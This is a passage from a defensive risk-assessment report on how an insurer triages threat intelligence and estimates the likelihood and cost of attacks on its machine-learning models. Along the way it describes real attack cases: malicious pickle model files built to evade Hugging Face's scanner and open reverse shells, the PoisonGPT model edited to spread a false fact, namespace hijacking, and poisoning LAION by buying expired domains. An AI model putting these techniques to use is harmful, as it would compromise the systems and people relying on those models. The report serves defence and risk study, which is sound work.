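The table lists the facts that would help the insurer assess poisoning and inversion, with the best available source for each.

| Fact to look for | Where to look | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: how the attacker got access | ATLAS case studies, AIID descriptions, fraud bureaus | Partial: few public cases |
| Poisoning: number of bad examples and size of the dataset | Research papers | **Gap:** reliable counts from real attacks are rare |
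| Poisoning: the trigger | Research papers | **Gap:** little from real attacks |
| Poisoning: names, versions and hashes of affected files | Vendor reports, mainly for files with malicious code | **Gap:** little on poisoned datasets or backdoored parameters |
| Poisoning: a confirmed victim | ATLAS case studies, AIID, sharing groups | Partial: no count of attempts or of unnoticed attacks |
| Inversion: what the model returned, queries needed, prior knowledge | Research papers | **Gap:** no well-documented criminal case to compare |
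| Inversion: whether the result resembles a real person | Papers that check more than a second model's score | Partial: many reported success rates are inflated |
| Inversion: a confirmed victim | None of these sources | **Gap** |
| Membership inference: error rates and share of members | Research papers | Partial: the insurer's own share of members may differ |
| Either: a software flaw that exposes the model or its data | CVE, NVD, KEV, EPSS | Small for known flaws |

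## How to decide whether a report changes the register

The insurer will receive far more reports than it can study closely, and most will concern software, models or attackers irrelevant to it. It needs an up-to-date list of what it runs so that it can safely discard those reports.

### The inventory

| What to record | Example at the insurer | Reports it helps to match |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's name, version, source and file hashes | Model C's base model, as downloaded | Malicious or backdoored model files |
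| Each dataset's origin and collection dates | The 100,000 support tickets, and the team that prepared them | Poisoned datasets, dishonest suppliers |
| Libraries and their versions | The software that searches Model C's shared folder | Software flaws with a CVE number |
| Who can change data or models | Claims staff, who set Model A's labels | Poisoning by insiders or with stolen passwords |
| Who can query each model, and what it returns | Model B's confidence score | Inversion, membership inference, model extraction |

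A model's name isn't enough to identify it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed this in a September 2025 exercise that MITRE includes. An attacker could register a publisher's abandoned name on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and upload a different model under it. Software that fetched the model by name would then receive the attacker's version, but comparing its hash with the original's would reveal the switch.

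For Model C, the insurer should keep the hash of the base model, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and the finished model's hash won't match anything in an outside report. The insurer should also store more than one type of hash, since a report may give only SHA-1, which can't be matched against an inventory of SHA-256 hashes. Model A produces a new file every week that exists nowhere else, so no feed will list its hash. The hash can still confirm that the model in use is the one the training job produced.

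Foundjem and colleagues count passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys as assets of a machine-learning system, along with its datasets and parameters. The insurer should at least list the credentials that would let someone replace a model or edit its training data.

### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. Software suppliers publish them so that customers can check whether they have a flawed library, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. Two formats are common:

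- CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, has component types for machine-learning models and data. It can include a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, training and performance.
- SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. It can record how components relate, such as which dataset a developer used to train a model.

Either would suit the insurer, so it should probably choose the one its suppliers and scanning tools already support.

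Governments have encouraged these lists. The joint guidance on AI data security from May 2025 recommends tracking where data came from and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. In August 2025, CISA published a draft update to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, which added a hash for each component. A G7 working group set out a shared vision for AI bills of materials the same year.

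A bill of materials usually lists what went into a model but omits who can query it and whether it returns a score, so the insurer has to record those facts itself. A supplier can also describe its training data as "public web data", which is too vague to match to a report about a particular dataset. Model A's weekly training job should generate a new bill automatically, because one written by hand would be out of date within days.

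### The triage procedure

An analyst can take each report through five questions, starting with those that are quickest to answer:

1. Does the report concern an attack on an AI system? If it describes attackers using AI against people or ordinary software, it goes to the owner of the general security register.
2. Does the organisation have the affected component or access route? For a file or library, the analyst searches the inventory for the hash or version. For a method such as poisoning through public submissions, they look for a system that accepts them. If the inventory doesn't settle the matter, the answer is "unknown" rather than "no", and somebody has to ask the supplier.
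3. How good is the evidence? The analyst grades the source and the claim separately.
4. Which technique does the report describe? The most specific ATLAS identifier helps the analyst find the register entries it might affect.
5. Does it change a likelihood, an impact, a control or nothing?

If a malicious file's hash matches a file on the insurer's servers, the analyst should call the incident response team and answer the remaining questions later.

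A report can change a likelihood by showing that more people are able or willing to attempt an attack. It can change an impact by showing that victims lost more than the insurer assumed. Some reports change neither but show that a safeguard doesn't work. The most common result will be no change, which the analyst should log with a short reason so that a colleague doesn't repeat the work when the same story reappears.

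#### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence agencies have long used a two-part scale, often called the Admiralty system:

| Grade | Source | Grade | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
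| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The two grades can differ widely. A careful research team may repeat a figure that nobody can trace, which would be graded B6. An anonymous post would start at F for its source, but if it gives the hash of a public file, the insurer can examine the file in isolation and raise the claim's grade to 1 if the file confirms it. Confirmation has to come from someone who checked independently, so ten news stories based on one press release don't count.

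A single report may also need several grades. For example, its claim that a file contains malicious code could be graded 1, and its claim that criminals are using such files against insurers graded 3.

### Which indicators work for models

Krawczyk and colleagues list four malicious files from Hugging Face, with a SHA-1 hash for each. ReversingLabs, the software security company that did the original investigation, found two models there. Both were in the PyTorch format, which it describes as basically a compressed pickle file. The four hashes therefore seem to cover two models, each listed once as the compressed file and once as the pickle inside. Having both hashes is useful because an attacker who recompressed the same pickle would change the compressed file's hash but not the pickle's.

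Loading either model opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. According to MITRE, the attackers seem to have broken the files on purpose, so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face checked uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which needed to read a file completely and didn't flag the broken ones. Hugging Face has since removed the models and changed the scanner.

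An exact hash is a good indicator for files like these because it is quick to check and almost never raises a false alarm if the listed hash is correct. But changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash.

Similarity hashing tries to solve this problem by giving similar files similar fingerprints. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from malware analysis, such as TLSH, which summarises a file in a short digest. They also describe deep hashing, which would extract features of a model, such as its parameters or architecture, and encode them as a string of bits. Software compares two models by counting the bits that differ. For example, 10110100 and 10110110 differ in one place, so they would be a close match.

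These methods might catch a modified copy of a known malicious file, but the review includes no tests of them on models. False alarms could be a serious problem because a popular model to which an attacker has added malicious code will resemble both the original and the many harmless versions made from it.

Similarity to a trusted model doesn't show that a file is safe, either. In an exercise called PoisonGPT, which MITRE includes in ATLAS, researchers edited the parameters of the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They uploaded it under a name one letter short of the real one. A similarity hash could well have placed the two models close together, but checking the file against an exact hash from the original publisher would have exposed the change.

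Neither kind of hash can show that a model learned a backdoor from its training data. A hash matches only if someone has already found the backdoor in that exact file and reported it.

Network addresses are weaker indicators than hashes. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four addresses that another security company, NSFOCUS, linked to a Hugging Face user who had uploaded nine malicious models. One was last seen in an attack in 2019, and two have no attack dates. Two of the four belong to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. The insurer could search its logs for connections to these addresses, but a match alone wouldn't prove much.

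Useful indicators of poisoned claims would look more like those in a fraud investigation, such as a bank account, phone number or repair shop that appears in many supposedly unrelated claims.

### From a STIX record to the register

A threat-intelligence platform is software that collects feeds, converts them to a common structure and links related records. ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF User Guide* (2025) explains how one such platform imports ATLAS. The software downloads the catalogue as a STIX file and turns each technique into an "attack pattern" and each defence into a "course of action". A second feed imports case studies as reports and links them to the techniques they involve.

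The insurer could connect the platform to its inventory. When a new record shares a hash, library version or technique identifier with the inventory, the software would open a task for an analyst with the record attached. It should match techniques by identifier rather than by name, because names change. For example, a copy of ATLAS from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, still lists "Adversarial ML Attack Implementations", which MITRE now calls "Adversarial AI Attack Implementations".

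A sample record in ThreatQuotient's guide shows why the software shouldn't change the likelihood in the register automatically. The record describes an exercise in which Microsoft's own red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. Its type is "incident", and the report attached to it has a reliability of "A - Completely reliable" and a separate confidence of 75 out of 100, which corresponds to "probably true" on the STIX standard's conversion scale. A rule that raised the likelihood for every well-graded incident would therefore count this exercise as a real attack, unless the rule also checked another field that labels the event a "research finding".

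Two techniques in the same sample have a confidence of 0. One is the use of valid accounts (stolen or misused logins), among the most familiar methods in computer crime. The 0 is probably a default that nobody changed, but a rule that relied on it would exclude the technique.

The grades are still useful for deciding what an analyst reads first. Software can safely block new downloads of a file with a listed hash, since a person can quickly reverse a mistake. A change of score affects budgets and priorities for months, so the risk owner should approve it after reading the analyst's reasons.

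### Four reports at the insurer

#### A malicious model file

Suppose an analyst receives the hashes of the Hugging Face files. Malware in a model file attacks the computer that loads it, but ATLAS covers it as Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), so the report passes the first question. The analyst finds no match in the inventory, then searches the download logs for both repositories in case a data scientist tried one of the models and deleted it. The search should go back to at least spring 2024, because Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* estimates from screenshots that the models went unnoticed for more than eight months before February 2025.

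The evidence that the files were malicious is strong, perhaps B1, because Hugging Face removed them and fixed its scanner. The evidence of a criminal campaign is much weaker. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a proof of concept.

If the insurer finds no match, the likelihood stays the same, but a control should change. If the insurer had relied on Hugging Face's scan, it now knows that a malicious file can pass it. The insurer could refuse pickle files and require a format such as safetensors, which stores parameters without executable code. This wouldn't remove a backdoor from the parameters, so the register entry for backdoors stays the same.

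#### An exploited flaw in an orchestration tool

In the next report, from May 2025, CISA added the Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw. Suppose the inventory shows that a contractor built a test version of Model C's document search on Langflow 1.2. The server is open to the internet and can write to the shared folder.

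CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, so a rating of A1 seems reasonable. The closest technique is Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049). The likelihood of a break-in rises immediately, and that risk belongs in the general security register. The AI register should cross-reference it because an intruder could put false documents in the folder.

It is harder to decide how far to raise the likelihood of false documents. ATLAS includes a comparable case involving Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work across many computers. Ray's job interface didn't check who was submitting work, so anyone who could reach an exposed cluster could run code on it. Researchers found evidence of reverse shells and cryptocurrency miners on such clusters. They also found exposed Hugging Face tokens that could have let an attacker replace a company's models, but MITRE describes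 this only as a possibility. People who break into AI servers may mostly want the computing power, so the insurer should raise the likelihood of false documents by less than it raises the likelihood of a break-in.

Installing the update fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it, so the likelihood should come down only after someone has checked the server and the folder for changes.

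#### A paper that makes poisoning cheaper

Many large image datasets are lists of web links, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In a 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues looked for links whose domains had expired. An attacker who bought those domains could serve different pictures to anyone who downloaded the dataset later. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures.

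Model A doesn't learn from web links, so the report changes nothing for it. The report could apply to Model B, because its supplier may have trained the underlying network on faces from such a list before the insurer added its own photographs. The answer to the second question is "unknown", and the analyst should ask the supplier whether it trained from links and whether it checked the pictures against their original hashes.

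The researchers bought domains and recorded requests for the missing pictures, which showed that people were still downloading the dataset. They didn't poison anyone's model. The paper is therefore strong evidence that the route existed at the time, but not that criminals use it. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) is already labeled "realized" because of other cases, so another exercise doesn't change the label.

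For now, the insurer only needs to note its question to the supplier in the register. If the supplier did use unchecked links, the insurer should raise its estimate of the probability that Model B contains a backdoor, though an attacker would still have to know which dataset to target and be able to present the trigger at the login.

#### A report on AI-written phishing

Suppose a vendor reports that criminals are using language models to write convincing emails to insurers' claims departments. The criminals are using AI rather than attacking an AI system, so the analyst stops at the first question and sends the report to the owner of the general register.

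The report could still matter indirectly. Claims staff set the labels for Model A, so someone who stole an employee's password might be able to mark fraudulent claims as honest. If the general register's owner raises the likelihood of stolen passwords, Model A's owner should be told. The AI register already needs a scenario for false labels from a compromised account, and the new estimate would help set that scenario's likelihood.

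### How bad evidence gets in

#### One event through five sources

An analyst could also easily count one event several times. Counting each source on the Hugging Face files, for example, would put five incidents in the register instead of one. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery in a press release on 6 February 2025, under the name "nullifAI", and Help Net Security covered it. MITRE made it case study AML.CS0031, and Krawczyk and colleagues included the hashes in their review. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software, added it to a catalogue of compromises as *nullifAI*.

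Software that removes duplicates by date would miss some of these duplicates. MITRE dates the case 25 February, 19 days after the press release, and marks the date as accurate only to the year. Titles don't help much either, since only some of the sources use "nullifAI". File hashes, repository names and a link to the original investigation identify the event more reliably.

#### Claims without cases

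Vendors have a commercial reason to make threats sound common, though some of their research is excellent. Trend Micro describes its contribution to ATLAS as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" against a model in the cloud. MITRE lists the same case, AML.CS0028, as an exercise by Trend Micro's own researchers. The researchers found over 8,000 exposed container registries, which are stores of packaged software, and about 70% of them allowed outsiders to make changes. The insurer should check its own registry for the same weakness, but MITRE's account describes what an attacker could have done to the models inside and identifies no victim of poisoning.

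Other figures are too vague to use:

- Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives an 89% rise in "AI-enabled adversary attacks". The phrase refers to attackers who use AI, so the figure would fail the first question even if the company listed every case.
- SecureWorld's *How Real Is the Threat of Adversarial AI to Cybersecurity?* cites a 2024 survey in which 77% of organisations had experienced an "AI-related" security breach. That could mean anything from a poisoned model to an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot.
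- Cyber Security News describes a compromised vision model that spread backdoors to more than 14,000 applications. It doesn't identify the model, so the insurer can't check whether it has one of those applications. An incident that large should have left other traces, and until the analyst finds some, the claim is a 6.

#### Planted reports

An attacker can also plant false evidence. In the VirusTotal poisoning case, several security vendors began to classify the altered files as ransomware, even though most of the files wouldn't run. Someone could similarly poison a feed about models by reporting the hash of Model C's legitimate base model as malicious. If the insurer's software automatically shut down any model listed in the feed, the false report would take the assistant offline without the attacker touching it. Automatic blocking should therefore apply only to new downloads, and a person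 should examine the file before anyone stops a running model.

### Tracing the figure of 500 attacks

Krawczyk and colleagues cite 500 attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS. They put 53.6% of the attacks (268) under models, 35.2% (176) under data and 11.2% (56) under deployment. The ATLAS catalogue has far fewer case studies than that, so an analyst would want to know where the 500 attacks came from. The citation leads to a 2025 preprint by Olutimehin and colleagues, *Adversarial threats to AI-driven systems*.

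The case studies in the July 2026 release of ATLAS are numbered from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, so there are at most 68, which is about a quarter of the number of attacks on models alone. Foundjem and colleagues, who also worked from ATLAS in 2025, took only 26 incidents from it.

The dataset may have counted each step of an attack separately. The first eight case studies in ATLAS average six steps each. At that rate, the 33 case studies in the September 2025 version would have had about 200 steps. Later case studies are often longer, so the true total was probably higher, but they would have to average 15 steps each to reach 500. The records could also have come from several sources, or from a simulated dataset named after ATLAS, and there is no way to tell without seeing them.

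The analyst should not add the 500 attacks to the register, either as a count or as percentages. Even if the collection is genuine, the percentages only reflect how its compilers classified the attacks they chose to include. If the insurer expected one attack a year on its AI systems and multiplied that by 35.2%, the resulting likelihood of poisoning would look precise but have no known basis. The analyst can log the claim as B6 and record the reason, which will save time when the same percentages turn up in a vendor's slides.

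## How to estimate likelihood and impact from few incidents

After a report passes triage, someone has to estimate the likelihood and impact of the risk scenarios it affects. Evidence on attacks against models is limited to a few surveys, some breach statistics, and incident collections that mostly depend on press reports. This is enough for a rough estimate, as long as the register shows how uncertain the estimate is.

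### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an early survey from Microsoft, reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six model stealing and four model inversion. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation had only one.) The votes show what organisations worried about, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fame of Tay, the corrupted Twitter chatbot, explains some of the votes for poisoning. Of the 25 organisations that answered a question about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

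Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 of them (17.3%) reported that they had encountered somebody getting around an AI-based system. From the descriptions, the researchers classed only five of these cases as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Of the other 19 answers, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking company computers to mine cryptocurrency.

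The share of respondents who had seen a deliberate attack on a model could therefore be as low as 2% (3 of 139) or as high as 10% (14 of 139, if all nine vague answers were real attacks). Neither number is a yearly rate, because the question had no time limit.

In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The insurer's own claims staff set the labels for Model A, its fraud classifier, so Model A should have a scenario for a disgruntled employee as well as one for a fraud ring.

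To find out how exposed companies are, the same team then surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, while 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but kept the data and the model private. The researchers suggest that low exposure may partly explain why they had found so few incidents.

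If that is right, an industry average understates the risk to Model A, which learns from claims that the public submits. If 0.5% of all organisations suffered a poisoning attempt each year, and all of them were among the 6.6% with accessible data, the yearly rate in that group would be about 7.6%. Insiders carry out some attacks, as the sabotaged labels show, so the true difference is probably smaller.

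More recent research adds little on frequency. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security education worried more about these attacks, but 12 answers are too few to estimate a rate. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) includes a collection of 32 anonymous incidents in its list of existing databases. To turn these into a rate, the insurer would need to know how many organisations could have reported an incident, and over how many years.

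Definitions also affect the count. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it leads to harm, such as damage to property or a violation of rights. If investigators caught a fraud ring's claims before the model learned from them, the attempt wouldn't qualify.

### Breach statistics

In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The previous year's figure was 13%, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

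The 20% is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach, so it can't be used as a yearly likelihood. IBM's UK announcement, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, says the report draws on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. If 10% of companies like the insurer have a breach in a given year, the yearly likelihood of a breach involving AI would be about 2%, and if 30% do, it would be 6%. Those figures would cover every kind of attack on an AI application, including a stolen password, so poisoning or inversion would account for only part of them.

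The "one in four" in IBM's title is a different statistic, about attackers who use AI, and belongs in the general security register.

### Whether attackers take cheaper routes

A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to move a model's output in a chosen direction. The face inversion attack on a copied model and many published evasion attacks rely on gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that threat models should take the attacker's costs into account. Someone who wants money will choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely a sophisticated attack on a model.

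The researchers present their evidence in slides from a February 2023 conference talk. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. A closer look at a few of the others turned up tricks known for decades.

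The slides also describe a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A query count is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, since it leaves out people's time.

Breach data support the same conclusion. In IBM's 2025 figures, 97% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that many of the AI-related breaches came from weaknesses in the systems around the model, such as misconfigured cloud services and compromised interfaces.

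Incident counts can miss covert attacks. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners hadn't heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about, including poisoning and inversion, so they would be unlikely to report one.

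The phishing study has a similar gap. It examined pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed attacks that made the detector confidently accept a page. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers varied too much to use. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limitation on their last substantive slide, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

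*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent source for the claim.

The argument that attackers will choose easier methods is strongest for Model B, the face login, because an ordinary photograph is usually easier to get than a face recovered by model inversion. It is much weaker for Model A, because filing false claims takes little money or effort. A fraud ring could even poison the model by accident if enough of its false claims are approved and enter the training data as honest ones.

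### Scoring methods

Many organisations score risks on a five-by-five matrix. They divide likelihood and impact into five bands each and multiply the two band numbers. Suppose the insurer's third likelihood band runs from 5% to 20% a year, its fourth from 20% to 50%, and its fourth impact band from €1 million to €10 million. A 19% chance of losing €9 million scores 3 × 4 = 12, and a 21% chance of losing €1.1 million scores 4 × 4 = 16. The second risk ranks higher, although its expected loss is €231,000 a year, compared with €1.71 million for the first.

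In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. If the frequent risks tend to be mild and the rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A register with many small chatbot failures and a few rare thefts of face data might well fit this pattern.

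Matrices do help when data are scarce, because they are quick to use and a wide band doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The insurer should at least attach numbers to its bands, because two managers can mean very different things by "unlikely".

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker would reach the flaw, what privileges they would need, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS requires no incident history, which makes it practical for a new flaw in the software behind Model C, the insurer's assistant. But its base score measures severity, so a 9 doesn't mean an attack is likely. Two flaws that score 5 also aren't equivalent to one that scores 10.

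OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System adapts this approach to AI agents. Version 0.5, from 2025, averages the CVSS base score with a second score for features such as autonomy, memory and tool use, then adjusts for evidence of exploitation. This might suit Model C if it starts issuing refunds. The average could understate the severity of a weakness in a plain classifier. If an analyst gave a poisoning weakness in Model A an 8 for severity and a 1 for agent-like features, the result before adjustment would be 4.5, even though the lack of autonomy doesn't make the poisoning less harmful.

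FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) breaks a risk into parts that people can estimate separately. In simplified form:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Practitioners usually enter a range for each part and run thousands of simulated years. The main objection is that this turns guesses into a precise-looking amount of money, which is a real danger with so few incidents. But the breakdown also shows which guess matters most, and practitioners can revise one part after a new report without changing the others.

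For the insurer's few AI scenarios, FAIR seems worth the extra effort. Management can still see the results on a matrix next to other risks, as long as the bands come from the calculated amounts.

### Updating the estimate after one incident

Suppose the insurer starts with an estimate of 0.1 poisoning attempts a year against Model A, or one every ten years. It represents its uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown rate, with shape 1 and rate 10. The average is the shape divided by the rate, which gives 0.1. This prior (the estimate before new evidence) carries as much weight as seeing one attempt in ten years at one company. It is deliberately vague, with 90% of the probability between about 0.005 and 0.3 attempts a year.

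The insurer then learns that ten comparable insurers reported one attempt between them over four years, or one incident in 40 organisation-years. If attempts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the insurer can update its estimate by adding the incidents to the shape and the organisation-years to the rate. The new estimate is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 2/50, or 0.04 attempts a year.

This assumes that the ten insurers noticed and reported every attempt. If only a fifth of attempts ever get reported, 40 years of reports contain about as much information as eight years of perfect observation. The estimate becomes 2 / (10 + 8) = 2/18, or 0.11. In general:

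attempts per year = (1 + reported incidents) / (10 + organisation-years × share reported)

With a 30% chance of success and a loss of €2 million, the expected yearly loss is 0.04 × 0.3 × €2 million = €24,000 in the first case and about €67,000 in the second. The table compares the results for several reporting shares and shows what the insurer would have calculated if the group had reported no incidents.

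| Share of attempts reported | Effective years | Attempts per year | Expected yearly loss | Same, with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.04 | €24,000 | €12,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.07 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.11 | €67,000 | €33,000 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.17 | €100,000 | €50,000 |

The incident doubles the estimate in every row. Changing the reporting share from 100% to 20% nearly triples the estimate, so the assumption about reporting matters more than the incident. The prior implied a loss of €60,000 a year. The same evidence lowers that figure if all attempts are reported and raises it slightly if a fifth are.

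One incident isn't enough to tell which reporting share is right. If the insurer considered 100% and 20% equally likely beforehand, seeing exactly one report would shift those probabilities only to about 39% and 61%. Averaging the two estimates with those weights gives roughly €50,000. The insurer would probably learn more by asking the other insurers whether they look for poisoning, or by having a fraud bureau search old claims for rings that nobody noticed.

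The analyst should also check what the other insurers count as an incident. If they report only successful attacks, and 30% of attempts succeed, at most 30% of attempts can appear in their reports, so the 100% row would be impossible. If they report a fifth of successes, 6% of attempts are reported and the expected loss is about €97,000.

The estimate is uncertain even when the reporting share is fixed. With a reporting share of 100%, the 90% range is 0.007 to 0.095 attempts a year, or an expected annual loss of €4,000 to €57,000. With a share of 20%, it is 0.02 to 0.26 attempts a year, or €12,000 to €158,000. These ranges exclude uncertainty about the chance of success and the size of the loss, so the register should give a range at least this wide.

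The calculation is less useful for inversion of Model B. An attacker with a stolen copy works out of sight, so the share of attempts that anyone reports may be close to zero. With no incidents in 40 organisation-years and a reporting share of 1%, an estimate of 0.1 would only fall to 0.096, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. The insurer could reasonably start lower, perhaps at 0.02, because there are easier ways to get an image of someone's face, but it should label that number as a judgement.

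### What each kind of evidence can change

Separating attempts, success and loss makes it easier to decide what a new report should affect.

| Evidence | What it can change | Example for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The attacker's cost, or whether an attack is feasible | A new method needs half as many false claims |
| Incident at a comparable company | Attempts per year | Another insurer catches a ring poisoning its classifier |
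| The organisation's own attack test | Chance of success | Simulated false claims fail to shift the model |
| A victim's account of its costs | Loss per success | Re-examining old claims cost more than the fraud |

A paper shouldn't go into the formula as an incident. It might lead to more attempts if cost had been holding attackers back, but the experiment didn't test that. The risk owner could raise the top of the range for attempts, record the reason, and check the new range against later incidents.

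Kumar and colleagues describe red teaming as a way to assess the likelihood of an attack. It helps estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed, but not whether anyone outside the company will make one. Suppose the insurer treats its 30% estimate as equivalent to three successes in ten earlier tests. It then runs 20 simulated poisoning attacks on a copy of Model A, and four succeed. The new estimate is (3 + 4) / (10 + 20), or 23%. At 0.11 attempts a year, the expected loss falls from €67,000 to about €52,000.

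That reduction is only as reliable as the test. Muhamed and colleagues found that the choice of poisoned examples can change the success rate enormously, so 20 runs with randomly chosen claims might be a poor guide to a careful attacker's success rate. The test also has to start where the attacker would. If the testers place false claims directly in the training data, they skip the investigators, and the insurer must multiply the measured success rate by the chance that enough claims would get past them. For example, if half of all rings got enough claims through and the model then shifted 46% of the time, the overall chance of success would be 23%.

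### Why technique maturity is not a probability

It is tempting to convert MITRE ATLAS's maturity labels into likelihoods, perhaps 10% for "feasible", 50% for "demonstrated" and 90% for "realized".

Training-data poisoning, a "realized" technique, shows the problem. At 90% a year, the ten insurers in the example should have had a poisoning attempt in about 36 of their 40 company-years. Even if they reported only a fifth of these, there would be about seven reports, but there was one. The label doesn't depend on how many organisations went unharmed or for how long, so a "realized" technique would not go back to being "feasible" even after ten years without an incident.

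The cases behind the labels also vary. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked realistic or even live systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attack maliciously.

A maturity label can still help set a prior. An attack that nobody has carried out outside a laboratory probably deserves a lower starting estimate than one with known victims, if the insurer is equally exposed to both.

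### The cost of a poisoned fraud model

The €2 million in the example needs justification. Suppose a fraud ring has taught Model A to pass false windscreen claims from one region, averaging €1,000 each. The largest cost is the extra fraud the insurer pays for before anyone notices, which depends on how many claims the ring files and for how long.

Ordinary breaches offer a rough guide to how long poisoning might go undetected. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary of IBM's research, companies took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it. Poisoning could take longer to find, because there may be no intruder or malicious file to detect. The low column below assumes ten false claims a week for ten weeks, the middle column 30 a week for 26 weeks, and the high column 60 a week for a year.

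| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fraud paid until detection | €100,000 | €780,000 | €3,120,000 |
| Re-examining past claims | €50,000 | €400,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Reviewing claims by hand while the model is off | €30,000 | €270,000 | €600,000 |
| Cleaning the data, retraining and testing | €20,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 |
| Complaints, legal advice and lost customers | €0 | €450,000 | €1,500,000 |
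| **Total** | **€200,000** | **€2,000,000** | **€6,520,000** |

The region normally produces about 58 honest windscreen claims a week, so the high case would roughly double the total. Someone ought to notice an increase that large within a year, which suggests the true figure is unlikely to be much higher for a single region. The first row should include only fraud that Model A would otherwise have caught, because the model misses some fraud even when nobody has tampered with it.

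The range is lopsided, so the middle value is lower than the average. A common rule of thumb estimates the average by counting the middle value four times, which gives (0.2 + 4 × 2 + 6.52) / 6, or about €2.45 million. Using this average instead of the middle value raises the expected yearly cost from €24,000 to €29,000, or from €67,000 to €82,000 if only a fifth of attempts get reported.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model could shorten the period of manual review. The insurer would need a version from before the ring's first claim. If the ring spent ten weeks poisoning the data and the insurer noticed 26 weeks later, that version would be 36 weeks old and would not have been trained on newer kinds of fraud. The false claims would also still be in the training window, so the next weekly retraining would reintroduce the problem unless staff removed them first. Keeping a year of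 old models is cheap by comparison, and testing a rollback in advance would show how much fraud the old version misses.

### The cost of a leaked face model

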